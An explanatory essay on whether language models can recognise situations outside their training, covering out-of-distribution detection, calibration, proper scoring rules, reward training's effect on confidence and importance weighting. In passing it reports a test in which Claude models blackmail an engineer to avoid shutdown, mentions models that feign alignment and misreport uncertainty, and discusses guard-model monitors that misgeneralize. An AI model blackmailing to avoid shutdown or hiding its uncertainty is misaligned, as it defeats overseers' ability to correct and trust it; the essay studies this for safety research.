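# Will aligned models know when they are outside the situations their training covered?

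## What it would mean for a model to recognise an unfamiliar situation

Companies train large language models to be helpful, honest and safe before releasing them. That training covers a limited set of situations, and people also use the models in others. Researchers call this difference between training and use a *distribution shift*. A model that could recognise such a shift could stop or ask a person before acting.

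In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, uses a coffee robot to illustrate why a model needs to recognise unfamiliar situations. In training, the robot's work surface holds only mugs and ingredients. In use, it also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three equally well because no training case had a vase in it. However capable the robot is, it cannot tell from these data which is right, but it could notice this and ask. Its developers could add vases to the training, but they cannot add everything, and some of what a robot will meet does not exist yet when they train it.

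*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the same ambiguity a general form, adapted from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Suppose some condition E holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards. Call an answer "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in the training data is then also saferous, so the data cannot show whether the model has learned to be safe or saferous. The data therefore cannot guarantee safety after training, but this does not make failure likely, since learning methods favour some rules over others that fit equally well. Plaut grants that AI systems sometimes extend their training correctly.

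Plaut's larger claim is that many safety failures have this origin. If a system had behaved badly in training, its developers would presumably not have released it, so bad behaviour in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had already listed distributional shift among five practical research problems, but Plaut defines it more broadly than most. He counts a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a model's refusals, as a distribution shift that an adversary causes on purpose. He also counts the move from supervised to unsupervised work, which is the change that would matter for a model that only pretends to be aligned.

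He admits exceptions. Some faults were present in training, but testers either missed them because they were rare or saw and accepted them. Several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely alone. Privacy problems have little to do with unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would miss these exceptions.

A related proposal, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), treats alignment as a problem of generalization. It represents what people want as a large family of specific requirements, trains on some of them, and tests on others drawn independently from the same family. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many new requirements a tester needs to estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and on the test requirements. The guarantee covers only that family. If no requirement in it mentions vases,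 a good score gives no assurance about how the model will treat vases. They acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture our intentions remains an open problem.

### How far the training reaches

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had *post-training*, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training is all the training after pre-training that shapes how a model answers and behaves. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the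 model learns to reproduce example answers, token by token. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

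OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested how far the effects of training a model on documents about AI behaviour generalize. After pre-training a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, a second on the same number about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which had found that such texts change behaviour. All three copies then had SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the "aligned" copy scored as the most aligned and the "misaligned" copy as the least, as expected. In most chat tests, those two copies scored about the same. In agentic tests, where the model acts through tools and has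 chances to cheat or scheme, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

That is one model and one kind of document, and other training has generalised further. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Anthropic that used documents about the principles the company wants its Claude models to follow, together with stories of AIs behaving well. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model beat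 a baseline with equal computing power on 44 of 53 alignment tests unlike its training data, and did significantly worse on three.

So good behaviour can generalise, sometimes to situations far from training, but it is hard to predict how far. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved in more distant situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. After the original tests were largely solved, Anthropic ran new simulated deployments in the summer of 2026 and found more concerning behaviour there. An overseer also can't use an average over 53 tests to identify the particular case in which good behaviour fails. That requires something that responds to the case itself.

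### Unfamiliar compared with what?

A situation is unfamiliar only relative to some body of data, and a language model is trained on several. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *out-of-distribution* (OOD) separately for each stage of training. An input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. The paper's example is a coding instruction in an odd format, where pre-training has covered the code but supervised fine-tuning has never covered the format. If the model fails on this input, it has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction, so the remedy differs from the one for missing knowledge.

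The blackmail test looks like a case of the same kind. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless conduct consisted of chats without tools, so post-training had given the model little experience of being an agent that reads a company's email. Pre-training covered the situation much better, because it includes plenty of science fiction about machines facing shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from such stories. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports their reading without proving it. If they are right, a detector that compared the scenario with pre-training text might well have failed to flag it as unusual.

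A situation can also be unfamiliar relative to a monitor's training data. Suppose a company trains a *guard model*, a separate classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on ordinary chats and then runs it on logs of tool calls. The logs may be familiar to the language model but unfamiliar to the guard model. Plaut raises this as an objection to having one AI supervise another, because if the supervisor misgeneralizes, the original problem returns.

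Measuring any of this is hard because developers rarely publish their training data, and the pre-training text is so large that hardly anything is clearly absent from it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by studying a small model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so typos are certain to be new to the model. Nobody outside the company can be that certain about what is new to a commercial model, which is partly why Plaut suggests using uncertainty as a stand-in for unfamiliarity.

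Shifts also differ in kind. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when a system that learned from handwritten digits meets printed ones. In a *semantic shift*, the system meets something for which it has no right answer, as when a classifier of cats and dogs gets a picture of an airplane. Researchers call an input *near* OOD when it resembles the training data and *far* OOD when it does not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a further complication for language models, which is that the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy can change while the requests look the same. If a shop shortens its refund period, an answer that used to be correct becomes wrong, and comparing customers' messages with earlier ones will not reveal the change.

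A warning is not always the right response to an unfamiliar input. A model trained on handwritten digits, for example, should simply read printed ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training an image classifier to be unsure about a set of outlying images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shifts, where the inputs look different but the same labels apply.

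### Wrong, unfamiliar or misbehaving

People tend to conflate three questions: whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, whether the input is unfamiliar, and whether the model still behaves as its developers intended. The answer to each question is more or less independent of the other two.

A model's answer can be doubtful even in a familiar situation. A model asked for the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century official will probably get the date wrong, though questions about birthdays are common in its training and nothing is wrong with its conduct. Li and colleagues document a similar gap between uncertainty and unfamiliarity in image classifiers. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, show several objects at once, and classifiers are unsure which label to choose even though the photographs come from exactly the data they trained on. Uncertainty scores separated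 these photographs from images outside that data only a little better than chance.

A model can answer correctly even when an input is unfamiliar. For example, it may solve a sum in an invented notation it has never seen, once the prompt explains the symbols. Unfamiliar inputs are more troubling when the model's uncertainty stays low. Li and colleagues tested a language classifier that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They set the threshold on its uncertainty so that it accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs. At that setting, it also accepted more than 95% of pairs from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another.

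They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies, which is a separate matter from whether any of them does. With unlimited data about cats and dogs, a classifier would have no remaining uncertainty about how to tell them apart, but it could still be shown an airplane. Their evidence comes mostly from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so it does not show that a language model, which can write "I have never seen anything like this", must fail in the same way. It does show that knowing which label fits best does not establish whether any label fits.

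Finally, a model can behave badly even when it has the facts right and the situation is familiar. An agent that blackmails an engineer may have understood every email correctly, in a scenario familiar from pre-training. Plaut's exceptions include a clearer case, in which testers missed a fault that was already present in training, so the input is familiar from every stage. Behaviour can also go wrong through *goal misgeneralization*, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal once the setting changes. The coffee robot, too, may predict very accurately that the vase will break, but that prediction does not settle whether breaking it is acceptable.

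### What an overseer can see

A model can give a sign of doubt through its token probabilities, through what it states about its confidence, or through what it does.

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the next token. The model computes a raw score $L(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp L(y)}{\sum_z \exp L(z)}$$

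*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) measures a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability of the letter it picks. A long answer has no such single number, and a low probability for a word in the middle of a sentence may only mean that several wordings would work.

*Stated confidence* is the confidence the model expresses when asked, such as "about 80% sure". It is generated text like the rest of the answer, so post-training can change it directly. *Behaviour* includes asking a question, handing the task to a person, and *abstention*, which means declining to answer or act because of uncertainty.

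An ordinary user of a chat product sees the model's behaviour and, on request, its stated confidence. The developer can also see token probabilities, but outsiders can see them only if the developer's interface returns them. When Plaut and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, the interface gave them probabilities but no raw scores. When an agent works alone for hours, nobody reads its remarks about confidence unless someone has arranged for it, so a request for help may be the only sign that reaches a person unprompted. The absence of a request is hard to interpret, because the agent may be rightly sure of itself or may have no tendency to ask. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends his proposal as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to detect a misaligned one.

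### Measuring the signals

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If a calibrated model answers only when its confidence exceeds 95%, at most 5% of its answers will be wrong.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero is perfect. The *Brier score*, which doesn't require groups, is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better, and it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

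The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means perfect ranking. The same measure works for detectors, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs replacing right and wrong answers.

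An overseer eventually has to pick a threshold, and two other numbers then matter. *Recall* is the share of the cases deserving a warning that get a *flag*. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that get one. (Li and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a false positive is a foreign input that the detector accepts as familiar.) A low false positive rate can still leave the overseer with many useless flags to review. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, and a monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 9 useful flags and about 100 useless ones.

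A model's confidence can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. If that model answers four of ten questions correctly, its average confidence is 0.84 but its accuracy is only 0.4. A second model that gets the same four right with a confidence of 0.4 every time is calibrated on these questions, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

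| | Confidence in the 4 right answers | Confidence in the 6 wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.388 |
| Constant confidence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

For the model with varying confidence, the four right answers are off by 0.1 and the six wrong ones by 0.8, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. (ECE depends on the grouping, and would be 0.44 if all ten answers were in one group.) Anyone who trusted the model's stated confidence and accepted every answer above 0.75 would accept all ten, including the six wrong ones. Flagging answers below 0.85 instead would catch all six wrong answers, for a recall of 100% with no false positives. The model with constant confidence has perfect calibration and a better Brier score, but no threshold on its confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

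Choosing the threshold of 0.85 requires some questions with known answers. Plaut and colleagues used 20 to choose their thresholds. If the subject then changes, so that right answers come with a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones with 0.9, the AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold lets every wrong answer through. An overseer might notice that the scores had risen, but would need new questions with known answers to set a new threshold.

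## Theory: why pre-training tends to calibrate a model and reward training need not

How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends largely on whether training scores the probabilities it assigns, as pre-training does, or only the answers it gives, as most reward training does.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and has to announce a probability. A *scoring rule* grades the announcement once the weather is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if announcing her true belief gives the forecaster the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if any other announcement gives a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that some authors treat the score as a reward and others as a loss, where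 lower is better.

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If rain has probability $p$ and the forecaster announces $q$, her expected log loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The slope of this expression in $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above. The loss is therefore lowest at $q=p$. The expected Brier score also has its minimum there:

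$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Other natural-looking rules do not work. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of absolute loss, the distance between the announced probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). A forecaster who thinks rain is more likely than not minimises the expected loss by announcing 100%. Accuracy, which counts only whether the outcome forecast as more likely occurred, is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives 51% and 99% the same score. The table shows the forecaster's expected results if the true chance of rain is 70%.

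| Announced chance of rain | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% |

Pre-training minimises log loss on the next token. A model that minimised it perfectly would give every token its true probability, and so would be calibrated. Real models fall well short of that, so their calibration needs another explanation.

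### Calibration in an imperfect model

A proper loss does not guarantee calibration by itself. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In the paper's example, the true probability is 0 on the left, one half in the middle and 1 on the right. The S-curve with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated, because no S-curve has that stepped shape.

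They also prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its confidences lowers the loss. Suppose a model gets only 60% of the questions right when it is 70% confident. Replacing "70%" with "60%" wherever it occurs would lower the average Brier score on those questions by 0.01. If the model is calibrated, no such relabelling can help, because each confidence already equals the success rate of its group. A model can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible one.

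A large neural network can carry out a simple relabelling with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to have made these easy improvements already. They suggest that older image classifiers were miscalibrated because developers trained them to fit small datasets almost perfectly, and a lower loss on those images no longer meant a lower loss on new ones. Language models learn from so much text that their loss on the training text is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

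Calibration does not prevent errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns if it hasn't learned them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model that doesn't know someone's birthday can be calibrated by spreading its probability over the whole year, but it still answers with a single date. Someone who reads only that date can't see the model's uncertainty.

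### From tokens to whole answers

Token probabilities give a confidence for multiple-choice answers but not for open ones, where a model might word the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

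Nobody trains base models to make their confidence match their accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it might match anyway. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Its log loss would fall if, on those questions, it gave slightly less probability to every wording of its leading answer. In general, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each wording of the leading answer by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $\tau$ can be any function of the confidence $c$ with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. They prove that a model is calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss on that set. They also prove a version for nearly calibrated models.

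The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that pre-training finds every improvement that a model could easily learn. An earlier theorem supports this for a simplified form of training, but nobody has proved it for language models. The explanation also needs an account of when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it must make the change at the first token, before it has written any answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if, at each point in the answer, it has access to the probability that the model will end up with its leading answer. The proof shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it.

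According to the theory, base models will be calibrated when they can predict in advance what they are likely to answer. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, which does not use log loss. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model often can't predict its conclusion before it has done the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four question sets were mathematical and two were factual. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, after written reasoning.

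Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because supervised fine-tuning, like pre-training, minimises log loss. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO brought new data as well as a new objective, so it can't fully separate their effects.

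Step-by-step reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics. Base models became underconfident, which would worry an overseer less than overconfidence. For example, if 60% of a model's attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, its most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

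To test the proposed cause, the researchers also trained small add-ons to five Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted these answers well, the model tended to be calibrated. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it could be useful when an overseer doesn't have them. But the theory links it to calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

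### What a reward does to confidence

Reward training has a different optimum. If training maximises expected reward and nothing else, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The optimum is then

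$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same for RLHF and RLVR. Practical algorithms approximate this optimum.

Take a group of questions on which a calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B a probability of 30%. A is right on 70% of them and B on the rest, but the model cannot tell which are which. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Let $a$ be the probability of A after training. The training objective is

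$$0.7a+0.3(1-a)-\beta\left[a\log\frac{a}{0.7}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{0.3}\right],$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}+\frac{0.7-0.3}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the last term is 4, so training multiplies the odds on A by $e^4$, or about 55. The odds rise from 2.3 to 127, a probability of about 99%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

The model has become more accurate, which is what the reward measures. Before reward training, a sampled answer was right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and now it is right almost 70% of the time. Without the penalty, the expected reward is one minus the expected absolute loss from the rain example, so the best policy would give the more likely answer 100% of the time. But log loss on these questions has risen from 0.61 to about 1.46. Reward training has made the same kind of adjustment as in Nakkiran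 and colleagues' proof, and continued pre-training on such questions would tend to reverse it.

The usual repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a number $T$. In this example, the $T$ that restores calibration is

$$T=1+\frac{2c-1}{\beta\log\frac{c}{1-c}},$$

where $c$ is the base model's confidence. It varies with $c$, so a single temperature cannot be right for every question:

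| Base confidence, equal to accuracy | Confidence after reward training | Temperature that undoes the change | Confidence with one temperature of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 6.0 | 55% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 5.7 | 70% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 4.6 | 86% |

A single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration here. The confidences also keep their order, so a threshold could still separate the safer answers from the riskier ones. Both results depend on the reward tracking correctness. If human raters preferred B's tone strongly enough to make B the more likely answer, no temperature would make A the more likely answer again.

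With $\beta=1$ the confidence in A would rise only to 78%, so the size of the effect depends on the training recipe. Its direction matches the finding by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that RLVR makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. They argue that the changes that maximise accuracy conflict with those that minimise calibration error. Several groups now add a separate reward for calibrated confidence.

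### Grading that favours guesses

Rewards also affect whether a model admits that it doesn't know. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that RLVR gives models an incentive to guess when uncertain, and Kalai and colleagues make the same point about tests. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine used this scoring.

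Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. In the example above, answering A would score 0.4 on average under the first rule and −2 under the second, so the model should answer in one case and abstain in the other. An auditor could vary the threshold and check whether the model's answers and abstentions change as they should.

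This would improve the model's behaviour without calibrating its token probabilities. Under the 50% rule, the best policy is still to answer A every time, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%. An overseer could tell from the answer that the model's confidence was above 50%, but not how far above.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but how far grading explains the behaviour of actual models is an empirical question. Models still commonly guessed without saying so a year later. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Some of the questions left out what they referred to, so a model could answer only by assuming what was meant. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, 27 stated the assumption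 or mentioned the missing context.

### Is a token probability a belief?

Some commentators object that after reward training, the probability a model gives an answer is no longer its confidence in that answer, as the argument so far has assumed. Someone who thinks "yes" is 70% likely to be right, and who must say "yes" or "no", should say "yes" every time. A calibration graph would show this as 100% confidence with 70% accuracy, though the person is still only 70% confident. In a base model, the probability of a token is a forecast of how the text will continue, but in a reward-trained model it is closer to a choice of what to say.

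So poor token calibration doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost information about what it knows. We might still recover the 70% by asking the model for it or examining its internal state. But rewarding only right answers does nothing to keep such a report accurate, whereas log loss acts directly on the token probabilities.

Nostalgebraist raised a different problem in a September 2024 post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. In pre-training, someone else wrote the text, so the model can get new information about the world from each sentence. If a physics professor calls a method the state of the art, the model can predict the rest of the page better by treating that claim as true. When the model writes, it continues from its own words. Any information in them that it did not already have is made up, but it has learned to treat earlier text as evidence. Post-training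 may make this worse by teaching the model to write like an ideal expert, who rarely stops to say that the last paragraph was mistaken.

On this account, every long answer moves a model somewhat away from its pre-training distribution, even when the question is ordinary. A high token probability late in the answer may only mean that the sentence fits something the model made up earlier. Sampling many answers to the question from scratch, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, should expose fabrications that vary between answers, but not those the model repeats. The post offers no measurements, and one reply gave a counterexample from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Partway through a proof, o1 began to state a fact, noticed that it had not yet worked it out, and went back to do so.

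### Calibrated where?

Calibration is always relative to a distribution of questions. Any model that makes mistakes is miscalibrated on a test made up only of false statements in which it has more than 50% confidence, because its accuracy there is zero. The theory concerns calibration on the distribution over which training minimised the loss.

Strictly, Nakkiran and colleagues' argument covers only models tested on the same distribution they were trained on. They apply it to trivia and school mathematics because pre-training text is so broad that it probably contains plenty of both. They would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. They add that, to be calibrated on several kinds of question at once, a model should be able to tell which kind it is facing.

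A model can stay miscalibrated on a rare kind of question even when the training data includes it. Suppose a model is 80% confident on a set of questions, and 1% of them are of an unusual kind. It is right on 30% of the unusual questions and 80.5% of the others. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated on the set as a whole, and replacing 80% with any other single number would not lower its loss. Recognising the unusual questions and lowering its confidence to 30% on them alone would improve its average Brier score on the set by only 0.0025. If the training data contained no such questions, learning to recognise them would not lower the training loss at all, so pre-training would not directly teach the model to do so.

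## Theory: what can be inferred when inputs change

A model whose confidence is right on average may still be overconfident on a rare kind of question. If that kind becomes common in use, the model's confidence will no longer be right on average. An overseer may be able to predict the new error rate from old cases if only the mix of inputs has changed, but not if new kinds of input appear or the right answers change.

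### Reweighting old cases

Suppose a company checks a model's answers to a sample of questions, called the *calibration data*. In this sample, 90% of the questions are type A, which the model gets wrong 5% of the time, and 10% are type B, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. The company then uses the model in a product where 20% of the questions are type A and 80% are type B. If the error rate for each type stays the same, the overall rate rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%.

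That "if" is the covariate-shift assumption. Let $p(x)$ be how common input $x$ is in the calibration data and $q(x)$ how common it is in use. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average for a given input, $E[\ell\mid x]$, is the same in both, so

$$E_q[\ell]=\sum_x q(x)\,E[\ell\mid x]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,E[\ell\mid x]=E_p[w(x)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

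So the error rate in use equals the error rate on the calibration data when each case is weighted by $w(x)$. This weight, called the *density ratio*, is how many times more common an input is in use than in the calibration data. The method is called *importance weighting*. In the example, the weight is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for type A and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for type B. Among 1,000 calibration cases, the model makes about 45 errors on A and 40 on B. The weighted total is 45 × 0.22 + 40 × 8 = 330. Dividing by 1,000 gives an error rate of 33% in use, without checking any answers from the product.

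Shimodaira applied the same identity to training in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). With plenty of data, weighting helps if the statistical model is too simple to express the true relationship, because it makes the model fit best where people will use it. If the model can express that relationship, unweighted training is best. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between no weighting and full weighting. A large neural network may therefore be flexible enough to train without weights, but estimating its error rate in use still requires them.

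The density ratio is usually unknown, but it can be estimated without any answers by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs to the product in use. With equal numbers of both, eight of every nine type-B inputs are from the product, so the classifier's odds that a type-B input is from the product should be 8 to 1, which is the weight for B. The odds for type A should be 2 to 9, so its weight is 0.22.

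Weighting has a cost in precision. A common measure is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of checked cases from the product that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times 0.22^2+100\times 8^2}\approx 155.$$

The 1,000 calibration cases give an estimate only about as precise as 155 checked cases from the product would, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 cases of type B. Its standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 checked cases from the product. If only 1% of the calibration data had been of type B, each type B case would have had a weight of 80, and the estimate would have been about as precise as one from 16 product cases.

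With a language model, someone also has to choose what counts as the input $x$. If $x$ is the full prompt, hardly any input occurs twice. A classifier may then separate the two samples perfectly by something trivial, such as a date, which leaves no usable weights. If $x$ is a coarse label such as the topic, the weights are easy to estimate but the assumption is harder to believe. Type-B questions in the product might be harder than those in the calibration data, and then their error rate would not be 40%.

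### Inputs with no precedent

Now suppose that 20% of the questions in the product are still of type A, but 70% are of type B and 10% are of a type C that never occurs in the calibration data. The weight for C would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. Types A and B together contribute 29 percentage points to the error rate, and C could contribute anything from 0 to 10. The company can conclude only that the error rate is between 29% and 39%, and more calibration data of the same kind would not narrow this range. If half the questions were of type C, the range would be 50 points wide.

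A careless calculation that drops C and rescales the other weights would hide the problem by giving an error rate of 32%. Accurate weights should average 1 over the calibration data, but here they average 0.9, which is a clue that something is missing. Unlabelled inputs can thus reveal a gap in the calibration data, but not how well the model handles the missing inputs. The vase on the coffee robot's work surface is a type-C input in this sense.

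### Confidence that survives a new mix

In the same example, a model that reports 91.5% confidence on every question is calibrated on the original data, where it is right 91.5% of the time, but not in the product, where it is right only 67% of the time. A model that reports 95% on type A and 60% on type B is calibrated on both the original data and the product, and would be on any other mix of A and B.

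| Reported confidence | Average confidence before | Brier score before | Average confidence after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% on everything | 91.5% | 0.08 | 91.5% | 0.28 |
| 95% on A, 60% on B | 91.5% | 0.07 | 67% | 0.20 |

Telling the two types apart improves the Brier score by only about 0.01 on the original data but by 0.08 in the product.

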